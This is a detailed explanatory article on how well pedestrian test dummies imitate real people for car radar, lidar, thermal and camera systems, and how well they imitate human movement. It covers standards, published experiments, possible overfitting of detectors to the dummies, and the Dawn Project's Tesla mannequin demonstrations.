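Movement toward or away from a radar shifts the frequency of the echo by *f* = 2*v*/*λ*, where *v* is the speed along the line of sight and *λ* is the radar's wavelength. The factor of two is there because the movement changes the length of both the outward and return paths. At 77 GHz, a torso approaching at 1.4 m/s shifts the signal by about 720 Hz, and a leg swinging forward at 3 m/s shifts it by about 1,540 Hz. The foot on the ground produces no shift of its own. This spread of frequencies is called the micro-Doppler signature, and it helps software tell a walking person from a post or a rolling bin.

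Yan, Doerr and colleagues recorded the signature of a person walking sideways across a radar's field of view and separated the contributions of the torso, arms and feet. The feet had the widest spread. Deep, Held and colleagues (2019), in *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies*, reproduced such signatures by treating the body as a set of moving points, each with its own reflectivity. The normalised mean square error between their simulated signatures and real measurements was less than 10 percent. A dummy's legs therefore need to move at the right speed and reflect with the right strength. If they reflect too weakly, their signal will have the correct frequencies but may be masked by the torso's.

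The figures of 720 and 1,540 Hz apply to someone walking straight toward the car. A pedestrian crossing the road moves mostly at right angles to the radar's line of sight, so if a car at 40 km/h and a pedestrian at 5 km/h are on a collision course, only about an eighth of the pedestrian's speed is along that line. The torso then shifts the signal by roughly 90 Hz and the faster leg by 190 Hz, on top of the 5,700 Hz from the car's own motion. A radar that collects signal for 20 milliseconds can separate frequencies about 50 Hz apart, so the 100 Hz difference between torso and leg is only about twice the smallest difference it can separate. Realistic leg movement should therefore matter more to radar when the dummy walks along the road than when it crosses in front of a fast car.

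ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the standard for pedestrian targets, includes an example graph showing limits on this spread for a crossing dummy. Independent checks of moving dummies are scarce. In all three later comparisons, the people and dummies stood still, and Rossman and colleagues left the leg motors off. Humanetics advertises a realistic micro-Doppler effect for its dummy, whose legs start when a motion sensor detects that the platform is moving, but its datasheet gives no measurements comparing the dummy with a walking person.

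### Lidar: brightness and outline

Most car lidars use infrared light with a wavelength near 905 nanometres, and some use about 1,550. The strength of the return depends on the surface's reflectance, which is how much light it sends back compared with a perfectly white, matt panel. Visible colour is a poor guide to reflectance at these wavelengths. Leaves absorb much of the red light they receive but strongly reflect light just beyond the visible range, and some black dyes are similar. The black shirt and blue jeans that ISO recommends could therefore be bright or dark to a lidar, depending on the dye.

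A material's reflectance can also differ between the two lidar wavelengths, 905 and 1,550 nanometres. *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* (Muckenhuber, Holzer and Bockaj, 2020) compared 488 spectra of materials found around roads. Reflectance was almost the same at 900 and 940 nanometres, but at 660 and 1,560 it differed from the value at 940 by up to 60 percentage points for some materials. Plants varied most. Skin and clothing were not among the materials, but skin contains a lot of water, which absorbs far more light at 1,550 nanometres than at 905. The dry surface of a dummy's face and hands could therefore match skin at the shorter wavelength and be much too bright at the longer one. Since clothes cover most of a pedestrian, the effect on the whole figure may be small.

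Euro NCAP specifies that the reflectance of its soft dummy car be measured between 850 and 910 nanometres. That range covers the common lidars but not those that operate at 1,550 nanometres.

According to Muckenhuber and colleagues, a change of 10 percentage points in reflectance can alter a lidar's maximum range by tens of metres. They also tested a commercial lidar on a panel half a metre square that reflected 10 percent of the light. The lidar detected the panel only up to 30 metres, although it should have reached at least 40 according to the manufacturer's figures. Dark clothing can also affect the measured shape. In *Mobile Robot Self-Localization with 2D Push-Broom LIDAR in a 2D Map*, soft black clothes weakened the laser return and made the measured distances more scattered. The robot still detected a person's leg at every distance tested, all of them at short range.

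Lidar software works with a point cloud, the set of positions from which pulses returned. An adult 1.80 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide returns only about seven points at 40 metres if the beams are half a degree apart. At that density, almost any upright object of the right size could stand in for a person. At closer range, the cloud begins to show whether the arms hang away from the body, how the clothes fall and whether there is a gap under the shoes. No published experiment seems to have compared the point clouds of an approved dummy and a person, so makers' claims of a realistic lidar response rest on their own tests.

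### Can a cold dummy stand in for a warm body?

Thermal cameras detect far-infrared radiation, with wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Skin at about 33 °C radiates most strongly near 9.5 micrometres, within that band. On a cool night, a person's face and hands stand out clearly from the road. An unheated dummy does not represent a pedestrian to a thermal camera. On the same night, it settles at roughly air temperature and almost disappears from the image. After an hour in the sun, its dark shirt may be hotter than a person's clothing.

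An evenly heated dummy would be visible to an infrared sensor, but its heat pattern would differ from a person's. A clothed person is warm at the head and hands, cooler across the torso and often cooler still at the feet, and the pattern changes with the weather and with how long they have been outside. ISO recommends basing the dummy's temperature limits on measurements of people, as it does for radar, but sets no temperatures in its main text. There appears to be no published comparison of a heated dummy with a person.

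Because thermal performance is optional under the standard, the laboratory has to know which sensors the car uses. An unheated dummy is a fair target for a car without a thermal camera, but if the car has one, the dummy makes the night test harder than a real encounter, and the manufacturer gets no credit for a sensor that could save lives in the dark. A laboratory can correct this by using a heated dummy, such as the one from 4activeSystems. Product descriptions can be confusing because "infrared" covers both the reflected light that lidar uses and the heat that a thermal camera detects. Humanetics, for instance, lists "IR-Systems" among the systems to which its dummy responds realistically, without specifying which kind.

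### Platforms, poles and joints

Dummies have hardware that real pedestrians don't. The adult dummy that Rossman and colleagues measured had tethers running from its neck to magnetic couplings underneath, a battery pack in its lower back and adjustable shrouds at its feet to hide the gap above the ground. Staff had to turn the shrouds to face the radar.

Small metal parts can greatly increase a dummy's radar echo. Three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the corner of a box, reflect radar straight back to its source. The radar cross section of such a corner is 4π*a*⁴/3*λ², where *a* is the length of its inner edge and *λ* is the radar's wavelength. Abadpour and colleagues used one with an edge of 4.4 centimetres to calibrate their equipment. Its calculated cross section was 0.3 dBsm, slightly more than the strongest echo they recorded from a whole person. A bracket or motor housing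 that formed a similar corner could dominate a dummy's echo at certain angles. Foam joints reflect little themselves, but if the conductive covering gapes at a hip or shoulder, radar can reach the metal inside.

4activeSystems (2023) advertises a platform that is 20 to 35 millimetres high and has "zero radar reflectivity". No platform can literally have zero reflectivity, and a figure in decibels for each viewing angle would be more useful. Lv and colleagues built their experimental platform from painted steel and expected the paint to reduce interference, but an ordinary coat of paint is far thinner than the radar wavelength and would have little effect.

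The platform might also explain why Magai and colleagues found their dummy's radar echo too strong at longer distances, since they always measured the dummy and platform together. From a radar half a metre above the road, a platform 5 metres away lies almost 6 degrees below the horizontal, toward the edge of a typical car radar's beam. At 15 metres it lies only 2 degrees below, close to the centre. The platform could therefore add more to the echo as distance grows, even if the dummy reflected radar exactly as a person does. To test this, the team would have to measure the platform alone, the dummy on a stand that radar passes through, and the two together, because the echoes interfere and one cannot simply be subtracted from another.

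Software that engineers tune heavily on test-track recordings could also learn to use the platform as a cue, because it is always under dummies and never under people. There is no published case of a production car doing this, but a radar or lidar that can resolve objects close to the ground makes it possible.

### What finer resolution reveals

A radar with poor resolution merges the whole pedestrian into one echo. Dummy designers can then match the strength of that echo even if a hip motor contributes too much and the chest too little. Without a lens, the radar used by Abadpour and colleagues had a beam 18 degrees wide and registered a person as a single point. With a lens that narrowed the beam to 1.3 degrees, it separated the head, torso and legs. Its bandwidth *B* of 5 GHz let it distinguish points 3 centimetres apart in depth, by the relation *c*/(2*B*), where *c* is the speed of light.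 A radar limited to the 1 GHz between 76 and 77 GHz can only distinguish points at least 15 centimetres apart in depth.

Imaging radars, which measure height as well as distance and direction, give cars some of this detail. A dummy with the right total echo in the wrong places could pass as a person on an older radar but look odd on an imaging radar. But imaging radars pick up this detail only when the car is close. A beam 1.3 degrees wide covers 90 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres. At 9 metres it covers 20 centimetres, but a car travelling at 40 km/h is then 0.8 seconds from impact.

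Lidar resolution is also increasing. With beams a tenth of a degree apart instead of half a degree, the outline that returned about seven points at 40 metres returns about 180. The sensor then detects fixed arms, tethers and a slab under the feet well before the car has to brake. Dummy makers will need to compare their dummies with people again for each new generation of sensors, and to compare individual body parts as well as the total return.

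## Whether camera systems recognise a dummy as a person

A dummy in a black shirt and jeans looks like a pedestrian to most drivers from twenty metres away. A car's camera records much the same picture, so signal fidelity is easier to achieve for cameras than for radar. It is less certain that the software will recognise the dummy as a person, because it learned to label people from examples and may rely on different cues from those a human uses.

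### How a detector arrives at "person"

Most camera systems use neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers (weights) that developers set by training on labelled pictures. *DeepAnomaly* (Christiansen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a small network that takes a picture 227 pixels square. Its first layers respond to edges, blobs and colours, and its deeper layers respond to more abstract patterns such as faces or vehicles. These layers reduce the picture to a grid of 6 by 6 cells, each with 256 numbers called features. Further layers turn the features into a score for each of 1,000 types of object.

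A pedestrian detector does something similar for many regions of each camera frame. In a simple design, it computes its confidence *p* that a region contains a person from the list of that region's features, *f*:

*z* = *w* · *f* + *b*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights *w* determine how much each feature counts towards "person", and *b* is a constant. The detector reports a person if *p* exceeds a threshold that the developers chose. Suppose a pedestrian produces a *z* of 2, which gives a confidence of 88 percent. If a dummy is the same except that it doesn't trigger a feature worth 2 points, perhaps one that responds to hair texture, its *z* is 0 and its confidence is 50 percent. With a threshold of 60 percent, the detector would report the pedestrian and miss the dummy.

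The formula also explains why a detector's confidences may not match how similar two objects look to a person. A difference that a human would barely notice changes the confidence if it is in a heavily weighted feature, while a difference in features with no weight has no effect. For example, a blank plastic face is obvious to a human at close range, but it may not affect a detector that relies on the outline of shoulders and legs.

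Researchers sometimes measure how similar two objects are to a network by the distance between their features. This distance doesn't determine whether the network recognises a dummy as a person either. A dummy can be far from people by this measure and still get the same confidence score as a person, or be very close and score just below the threshold.

A dummy's surroundings also affect whether a camera system recognises it as a person. In *Augmented Reality based Simulated Data (ARSim) with multi-view consistency*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Anwar, Choe and colleagues (2024) distinguish an object's shape and texture from incidental properties of the picture, such as landscape, brightness and sharpness. They warn that networks often learn a spurious link between those incidental properties and the label. Most pedestrians in training pictures are probably on pavements and crossings,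 among shops and parked cars. A dummy on an empty test track lacks that context, which could lower its score, but it also stands out against the plain background, which could raise it.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors and found that they missed real people with aligned legs more often than those with legs apart. They also missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common in the data. ISO's static adult dummy is posed in mid-step, with its legs apart. A detector that has more trouble with aligned legs could therefore recognise the dummy more easily than a person waiting at the kerb, even if the dummy's surface looked exactly like a person's.

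A camera also has to estimate how far away the pedestrian is, and one common method uses the point where the feet meet the road. ISO recommends that a dummy's shoes be no more than 25 millimetres off the ground. With the shoes at that height, a dummy seen from a camera 1.3 metres above a flat road appears about 2 percent too far away, or half a metre at a distance of 24 metres. This is less than the average position error of about 0.75 metres that Anwar and colleagues report for real people, but it always makes the dummy appear too far away, so averaging over several frames doesn't remove it.

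### Detectors tested on people and mannequins

An experimenter could compare dummies with people directly by filming an approved dummy and a varied group of people in the same places, running the same detector on all the footage, and measuring detection rates, confidence scores and the distance at which the detector first found each figure. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, but several projects have recorded suitable footage for other purposes, mostly on farms.

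In *FieldSAFE*, Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues (2017) published about two hours of recordings from a tractor mowing grass in Denmark. The tractor carried lidar, radar and several cameras, including a thermal one. The team placed adult and child mannequins, barrels and other obstacles in the field. In a separate session, four people walked about at random, crossed the tractor's path, and sometimes sat or lay down.

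These recordings contain nearly everything needed for a comparison, but the mannequins stayed still while the people moved, so a difference in detection could come from movement or pose. The published labels include "human" and "barrel" but not mannequins. A researcher could still tell the mannequins from the people, because the team mapped fixed obstacles and moving people separately. Korthals, Kragh and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Modal Detection and Mapping of Static and Dynamic Obstacles in Agriculture*, ran camera, lidar and radar detectors on the recordings to combine the sensors' data into a map of the field, not to test whether a mannequin can replace a person.

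Christiansen and colleagues labelled people and mannequins separately in 48 test images taken 2 to 20 metres from the obstacles. Their method measures how far the internal representation of each part of an image is from that of an empty field. It does not measure the distance that matters here, between a person and a mannequin, and both can be very unlike grass without being like each other.

There is some evidence, from one car, that a detector can recognise a dummy as a pedestrian. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student-built car that won a self-driving competition twice. In one of the competition's challenges, the first pedestrian was a child-sized dummy, and the car's detection and tracking worked largely as expected. Without matching runs with a child, this result doesn't show whether the car would have detected a child at the same distance.

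### The barrel that stood for a farm worker

The clearest experiment on what can go wrong used a much cruder stand-in, a barrel-shaped obstacle meant to represent the head and torso of a seated person. A draft of ISO 18497, a safety standard for highly automated farm machines, required machines to detect this obstacle 99.99 percent of the time. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines*, Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) set out to show that a camera system could meet such a requirement without detecting people.

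They filmed five short videos of the obstacle with an iPhone 6 and extracted 437 frames. They cut small sections from these frames, some showing the obstacle and some not, and added sections of other photographs as further negative examples. This gave 1,925 positive and 11,550 negative examples. They then took AlexNet, an image network that other researchers had trained to recognise 1,000 types of object, and replaced its last layer with one that had two outputs, obstacle or no obstacle. Retraining took an hour or two on a single graphics card.

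The team ran the network on recordings from a tractor in row crops and in tall grass, which often hid much of the barrel. People also appeared in both settings, and animals appeared in the row crops.

| | Row crops | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches on which the network found the barrel | 14 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Distance at first detection | 10 to 20 m, average 14.6 m | About 6 m |
| Share of barrel sightings it detected, frame by frame | 36.7% (2,851 of 7,770) | 28.1% (307 of 1,094) |
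| Share of its detections that were correct | Over 99.9% (2,851 of 2,852) | 90.8% (307 of 338) |

The camera system detected the barrel on every approach but did not detect the people. Most of the false detections in grass were of the tractor itself, which the team could have masked out because it was always in the same part of the picture.

The low frame-by-frame detection rates are less serious than they look, because a machine needs only one reliable detection in time to stop. Steen and colleagues attribute the misses largely to frames in which the barrel was still beyond the network's range. A tractor moving at 10 km/h and braking at a gentle 3 m/s² stops in about 1.3 metres, plus the distance it covers while the system reacts.

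A bigger weakness is that the experiment did not establish a success rate of 99.99 percent. Steen and colleagues compare that requirement with the share of detections that were correct, which leaves out the times the system missed the obstacle. The system succeeded in all 22 approaches, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13 percent. Showing a 99.99 percent success rate would take roughly 30,000 approaches without a failure. The draft did not make clear how to measure success. Steen and colleagues call their results preliminary because they had not tested the system in varied weather.

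They also built the network to make their point. It had no output for "person", so it could not have reported one. Some of its negative examples came from a database of photographs of faces, with the faces left out, so it may even have learned that clothed shoulders and arms were not obstacles. The experiment was meant to show that detecting the barrel does not imply detecting people. One counterexample is enough for that, even though a manufacturer would be unlikely to sell such a system on purpose. The experiment does not estimate how often real machines have this fault.

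Steen and colleagues acknowledged that the barrel made sense for lidar, ultrasonic sensors and other devices that measure shape or distance. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) uses an even simpler surrogate for testing trains, a plain cube with edges between 0.5 and 3 metres. It argues that machine-learning methods for classifying obstacles are not yet ready for licensing, so a train's quick decisions should depend on whether something is on the track, whatever it is. A cube is a reasonable substitute for a person when testing a system that stops for anything large enough. But a car that brakes harder or earlier for pedestrians than for other objects must be tested with a surrogate that its software classifies as a pedestrian.

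Steen and colleagues recommended a more lifelike figure that could stand, sit or lie down. It would keep the barrel's prescribed colour, material and temperature (the draft used hot water to imitate body heat). They acknowledged that even this figure would not guarantee that a machine detects real people.

The first published edition of the standard still specified a test object. The contents list of its Danish version, Danish Standards' *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2018), shows a clause for it in the main text. ISO later split the standard into four parts. In the final draft of the fourth part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors*, test objects appear in an annex marked "informative", meaning it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Another informative annex covers the physical properties of humans and objects. ISO published the fourth part in July 2024.

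The general standard therefore no longer requires manufacturers to use a particular test object, although standards for specific machines still can. This removes the incentive to build a detector for a single barrel, but two manufacturers may now test against different objects. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) reports that a working group of VDMA, the German machinery association, was still drawing up specifications for test objects suited to farms.

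Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021), in *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, used a child dummy designed for road tests, made by 4activeSystems, to test sensors for a driverless feed mixer. The manufacturer told them that the dummy was not a worst case for any sensor, because it was meant for testing driver assistance. ISO's road standard calls for clothing that reflects 40 to 60 percent of near-infrared light, whereas a standard for driverless industrial trucks requires a target that reflects 2 to 6 percent. The team dressed the dummy in black cotton that reflected less than 2 percent. A dummy that is adequate for testing driver assistance may be too easy to detect for testing a driverless machine, which has no driver to brake if the sensors miss someone.

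### Whether developers tune cars to the dummies

Road dummies look far more like people than a barrel does, so a detector trained only on dummies would probably find many people as well. The risk for cars is that a system recognises the dummy a few frames sooner than it would a person, a gap that is smaller and harder to notice. Carmakers could create such a gap because they know the targets in advance. Euro NCAP names the ISO standard that its adult and child dummies follow, and anyone can buy the same make of dummy that the laboratories use.

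Anwar and colleagues document one case of developers training a detector on the dummies. They started with 2.2 million scenes from real driving, containing 6.3 million labelled people. They then made digital copies of Euro NCAP's adult, child, bicycle and motorcycle dummies and used two methods to generate about 50,000 scenes each, covering 21 of the programme's test scenarios. One method inserted the digital dummies into real camera pictures, and the other rendered the whole scene by computer. Finally, they measured how well the trained networks detected physical dummies in 48,000 recorded scenes.

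Adding a small share of generated scenes to the training data improved detection of both pedestrian and rider dummies, and adding more improved it further. Each generated set contained about 31,000 pedestrians, only half a percent of the number of people already in the training data. If the network had already processed dummies exactly as it did people, so few extra examples should have made little difference, so the dummies probably differed somewhat from the people in the original training data. The test scenarios may also have differed from that data, and the results do not separate the two explanations.

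The method of generating the scenes also made a large difference. The team trained networks on the generated scenes alone and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when a network finds every object without false alarms. For pedestrians, the network trained on dummies in real pictures scored 0.52, and the one trained on fully rendered scenes scored 0.10. Both sets contained the same four dummies in the same numbers and covered the same test scenarios, so the difference probably came from the lighting, the backgrounds and how the dummies blended into them.

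The paper does not report whether training on dummies changed the detection of real people. It might have helped, because when the same team added more than 40 ordinary digital pedestrians and riders to the training data in a separate experiment, average precision on real people rose from 0.807 to 0.818. The published scores come from differently trained networks, so they cannot be compared directly. NVIDIA has large sets of real scenes with people and with dummies, so it could run one detector on both and publish the two scores.

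This research does not show that any car on sale uses these networks. But the team describes detecting the predefined dummies as the key perception task for the safety rating, and it published the method openly. It evidently regarded training on the test objects as ordinary engineering.

Developers can also tune a system to a dummy unintentionally, even if the training data contains no pictures of one. Suppose they choose a braking threshold by replaying recordings from the test track. The system classifies the dummy as a person with at least 90 percent confidence in nearly every frame, so they set the threshold at 80 percent, which eliminates many false alarms. If the system then classifies someone in an unusual pose as a person with only 70 percent confidence, the car will brake late or not at all.

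The dummies change to suit the detectors as well. AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360* advertises a dummy designed with sensor perception and categorisation in mind. A dummy that cars fail to recognise is useless for testing. But if dummy makers adjust their products until cars recognise them, and developers adjust their cars until they recognise the dummies, cars can get better at recognising dummies without anyone checking whether they recognise real people as reliably.

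There is no published evidence that a carmaker has deliberately designed a production car to cheat in dummy tests. However, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) warn in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that developers could fine-tune a system to react to standardised targets but not to pedestrians with different clothing and appearance. The team includes a researcher from BASt, the German federal road research institute. The warning is plausible partly because Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Ordinary training could also make a braking system respond more reliably to the dummy than to real people, without a separate test mode and without its developers noticing.

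### Making the test harder to learn

Euro NCAP (2025) varies its standard scenarios with what it calls robustness layers, which are meant to expose systems that work only under the exact test conditions. The changes to the dummy's movement make it harder to tune a car to one particular crossing, but the dummy looks the same throughout, so they do little to expose a detector that is overfitted to its appearance.

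According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, newer European rules for automated driving state what a vehicle must do across a range of conditions and do not limit the possible test cases. Authorities can buy production vehicles and retest them against those requirements, so in principle they could use a mannequin that the manufacturer had never filmed.

The most direct defence is to keep the target secret until the test, but a manufacturer could then fairly object that the figure did not look enough like a person, and nobody outside the laboratory could check. This would be a particular problem in the United States, where safety standards have to be objective. The target would also stop being secret once the first manufacturer received its test footage.

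Selecting dummies at random from a large published set would avoid most of these difficulties. AB Dynamics' dummy already has arms and a head that test staff can swap. Five heads, four arm positions and twenty outfits would give 400 figures, each with a known specification. The laboratory would draw a few after the manufacturer had handed over the car. A developer could train a detector on all 400, but that detector would depend less on the details of any one figure. Results would be less repeatable, because one car might be tested with harder figures than another. Laboratories would need more runs, or would have to use the same draw for cars they wanted to compare.

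### The Tesla mannequins

Whether a mannequin can stand in for a child became a public dispute in August 2022. The Dawn Project, a campaign led by the American software entrepreneur Dan O'Dowd, released a video of a Tesla repeatedly hitting a child-size mannequin on a California racetrack. The mannequin stood still in a lane marked by traffic cones. The campaign said the car was using Full Self-Driving Beta, a Tesla driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision.

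Tesla demanded that the campaign take the video down. In its letter, the company said the tests misrepresented its technology and pointed to the results of independent testing agencies. Some Tesla supporters questioned whether the system had been on, and the campaign responded with more footage and signed statements from the people involved. Others objected that a mannequin is not a child, so the software might have been right not to treat it as one. To show that the software recognises real children, a few owners filmed their cars stopping for them, and NHTSA warned the public never to try this.

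The objection has some merit, because a detector can respond differently to a mannequin and a person, and the campaign did not show that its mannequin met the ISO specification or that other cars recognised it as a child. The independent agencies' dummies have at least been through a formal process. But those agencies also use a child dummy to test pedestrian braking, so Tesla could not rely on them and reject mannequins in general. It could only argue that this particular mannequin or set-up was unsuitable.

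Critics of Tesla could also reply that the classification should not have mattered. An upright, child-sized object was standing in the car's lane, and a driver who noticed it would have stopped or steered around it without first deciding whether it was alive. This argument is strong for a stationary object in plain view but weaker for a figure that enters the road at the last moment, because a car that braked hard for every object near its path would often brake unnecessarily.

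The owners' videos did not settle the dispute, since they involved different cars, places and speeds. A fair comparison would keep the car, software version, lane and speed the same and replace the campaign's mannequin with an approved child dummy. If the car stopped only for the approved dummy, that would support the objection to the mannequin. If it hit both, Tesla could no longer blame the campaign's choice of mannequin. Neither result would show how the car responds to real children, and data on them are limited. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared detectors on a test set of 589 labelled figures, of which only about 41 (7 percent) were children.

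In June 2025, the Dawn Project staged another demonstration in Austin, Texas, this time with a school bus. According to the campaign, in all eight runs a Tesla Model Y using a newer version of the software drove past the stopped bus, whose red lights were flashing, and hit a child-size mannequin that crossed its path. The objection about mannequins applies only to the collisions, because the bus was real and the law required the car to stop for it whether or not a child was crossing.

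## How dummies move and what real pedestrians do

After a car recognises a dummy as a person, it still has to estimate where the dummy will be a second or two later. This is easy in a crossing test, because the dummy moves in a straight line at constant speed, and Euro NCAP lets it stray at most 5 centimetres from that line. Real pedestrians hesitate at the kerb, change pace, turn and respond to the approaching car. A system may therefore predict their paths badly even if it predicts the dummy's almost perfectly.

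### How people cross a road

*A Generalised Approach to Active Pedestrian Safety Testing* (Doric, 2017), a doctoral thesis on pedestrian dummies, cites an earlier study that sorted crossings into five patterns.

| Path across the road | Share of pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Straight across at a right angle | 26% |
| Straight across at first, then turning towards the destination | 31% |
| Straight across at an oblique angle | 9% |
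| To the middle of the road, along it, then on to the destination | 16% |
| At a right angle near both kerbs, oblique in between | 18% |

Only the 35 percent who keep to one straight line cross the whole road as a dummy would. The mismatch is smaller in a braking test, which covers only the start of a crossing. In Euro NCAP's test with an adult walking from the near side, the dummy sets off 4 metres from the car's centreline. Someone who turned in the middle of the road could still have walked those 4 metres in a straight line.

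The dummy's speed is realistic for walking but not for running. According to Doric, people under 65 cross at an average of 4.5 km/h and older people at 3.5 km/h, while the walking dummy moves at 5 km/h. Doric gives 19 km/h as a typical running speed, but Euro NCAP's running dummies move at only 8 km/h for the adult and 5 km/h for the child. A person running at 19 km/h would cover the 6 metres from the adult runner's starting point to the car's centreline in 1.1 seconds, while the dummy takes 2.7 seconds. The difference matters because Doric reports that darting or running into the road is the main cause of over 12 percent of fatal pedestrian accidents.

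People also react to the car. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of a Generic Autonomous Emergency Braking System* cites observations of pedestrians who stopped, slowed down, sped up, got out of the way, gestured or nodded as a car approached. The dummy does none of this and keeps walking towards the collision point whatever the car does.

### From fixed legs to driven knees

The simplest dummies cannot move their limbs. AsPeCSS, a European project that compared early dummies, found that camera systems had trouble detecting those with an unrealistic posture. Later designs added a motor in each hip that swings the upper leg, and the lower leg follows passively, like a pendulum. Doric describes Euro NCAP's 2017 dummies as working this way.

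Brook-Jones (2023), in *AB Dynamics launches next-generation pedestrian ADAS target*, describes a newer dummy with driven knees that move independently of the hips, and with shoulders and a neck that can also move. The main benefit of driven knees is that the dummy can appear to plant its feet. When a person walks, the foot that carries the weight stays still while the body passes over it. A dummy's body rides on a platform, so to look planted, its supporting foot has to move backwards relative to the body as fast as the platform moves forwards. If the legs swing at the rate for 5 km/h while the platform travels at 8 km/h, the foot slides along the road at 3 km/h.

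Joseph Kelly, chief engineer at the dummy's developer DRI, calls this sliding "Flintstoning" and warns that a braking system might not classify the dummy as a pedestrian. Kelly offers no measurements, and DRI has a product to sell, but the claim is plausible because some detectors look specifically for shoes and legs, and radar can pick up the speed of the feet through micro-Doppler. An engineer could test the claim by running the same dummy at the same car with its gait in step and then out of step with the platform.

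Dummies with a fixed gait are most likely to slide when they speed up or slow down. In current tests this happens mainly in the first metre, before the dummy reaches its set speed. If a test included a pause or a change of pace, the leg movement would have to change with the dummy's speed.

Euro NCAP approved the adult version of the dummy in March 2024 (Wood, 2024, *Euro NCAP approves pedestrian target for ADAS testing*). Carmakers can use its moving arms and head in development, for instance to imitate someone looking at a phone. The ratings do not require these moving parts, and laboratories can replace them with static ones for official tests.

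Even this dummy has far fewer joints than a person. Doric counts 38 independent joint movements in the human body, excluding fingers and toes. Doric estimates that a dummy needs four of these for basic walking, nine if it also moves its arms and head, and 21 to reproduce complex movements. Doric built a life-size dummy with air-driven artificial muscles, designed to replay recorded human movement, and tested it with a car.

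### What the body reveals about the next step

To find out what such a dummy should imitate, Doric fitted motion sensors to ten men aged 21 to 30, had them walk, run, stop and turn along set paths, and catalogued 16 movements.

| Type of movement | Movements recorded | Main effect on the body |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Walking, running | Faster leg swing and more twisting of the chest when running |
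| Change of gait | All six switches between standing, walking and running | Chest tips forwards when starting to run and backwards when slowing from a run |
| Change of direction | Turns of 45° and 90°, walking and running | Body leans into the turn, most clearly in a 90° turn at a run |
| Both at once | Turns of 45° and 90° while switching between walking and running | Forward or backward tipping combined with a sideways lean |

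The men leaned forward most when they went from standing to running, and less, but still clearly, when they went from walking to running. Their chest angle barely changed when they went from walking to standing. This is a problem for prediction, because a car most needs to distinguish a person who walks up to the kerb and stops from one who walks on. Chest angle seems to help with people who suddenly start running, but a car would need other cues, such as the legs or head, to anticipate a stop.

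Doric calls the lean a "pre-indicator" of a change in speed, but the recordings show the chest tipping during the change, and the analysis does not state how long before it the lean begins. A car that can already measure the pedestrian's speed gains only the time between the start of the lean and the change in speed. The men also knew what they were about to do and had no traffic to watch, and an old person or a child might move differently. The catalogue is a reasonable list of what a dummy should be able to do, but it does not show how well a car could predict a real crossing from these movements.

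### Why prediction raises the stakes

A basic braking system assumes that a pedestrian will keep their current speed and direction. If *x* is the pedestrian's position and *v* their speed, the predicted position after a time *T* is *x* + *vT*. This prediction is almost guaranteed to be correct for a dummy, because the dummy is set to move at a steady speed in a straight line. If a person stops abruptly, the error is *vT*, which at 5 km/h is 0.8 metres after 0.6 seconds and 4.2 metres after three seconds.

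A system that brakes at the last moment, about 0.6 seconds before impact at 40 km/h, has to predict the pedestrian's movement only over that short time. A system that slows gently three seconds before a possible conflict cannot assume that the person will keep moving in the same way. It has to judge whether the person intends to cross, and a dummy on a platform shows few signs of intent. The test may then hide the advantage of a good predictive system, because simple extrapolation works just as well. Such a system could also score worse if it has learned that people lean forwards or look round before they step out, because the dummy does neither.

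Fonseca Alexandre de Oliveira and colleagues criticise Euro NCAP's crossing test because the dummy moves in a straight line at constant speed. They simulated 165 encounters between a car and a less predictable pedestrian, which chose its own path and pace and was set to behave as riskily as possible. Without automatic braking, 16 encounters ended in a frontal collision. Automatic braking prevented three of these, or 19 percent. Earlier simulations, mostly with pedestrians who walked straight across, had found reductions of 20 to more than 50 percent.

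The team suggests that braking systems may do worse in real life than those earlier results imply, but acknowledges that the difference is unlikely to be significant. With only 16 collisions, the result is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 4 to 46 percent. One author works for the company that makes the pedestrian model.

The braking system was also quite weak. It triggered one second before the predicted impact, waited 0.2 seconds, and took another 0.4 seconds to reach full braking at 0.9 g. With those settings a car can stop in time only from about 38 km/h or less, but the simulated speeds went up to 60 km/h. At the higher speeds it would often have hit a pedestrian walking at a constant pace too.

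The simulated car also braked for pedestrians who were just waiting at the kerb. Its safety system calculated time to collision by dividing the distance to the pedestrian by the relative speed, without checking whether their paths would cross. Adding that check would eliminate many false alarms for people standing still. False alarms are harder to avoid when someone is still walking towards the kerb and is about to stop. The team concludes that safety systems need to predict intentions, which is true in general, but the missing check is a simpler explanation for why the car braked for people who were waiting.

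### A predictive car meets a dummy

In *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022), Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues took a car with predictive software to UTAC, a French test centre that runs tests for Euro NCAP. The team, mostly from the University of Alcalá in Spain, had developed the software.

In the most relevant test, a dummy with a movable head walked alongside the road, stopped, turned its head towards the car and then crossed. The car's software located the dummy's facial features and treated a face turned towards the car as a sign that the pedestrian wanted to cross. The car then lit a green signal to show it would give way and slowed smoothly from 40 km/h, stopping 6 to 7 metres short of the dummy.

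This shows that software can find a face on a dummy and use it as a cue, but is weak evidence that the car can predict intentions. A real person who looks at an approaching car may well decide to wait. In another run the dummy walked alongside the road without crossing, but the team describes no run in which its face turned towards the car and it then stayed where it was. A car that gave way to every face turned towards it would therefore have passed the test. Giving way like this might be acceptable on a quiet street, but on a busy one the car would keep stopping for people who were only checking the traffic.

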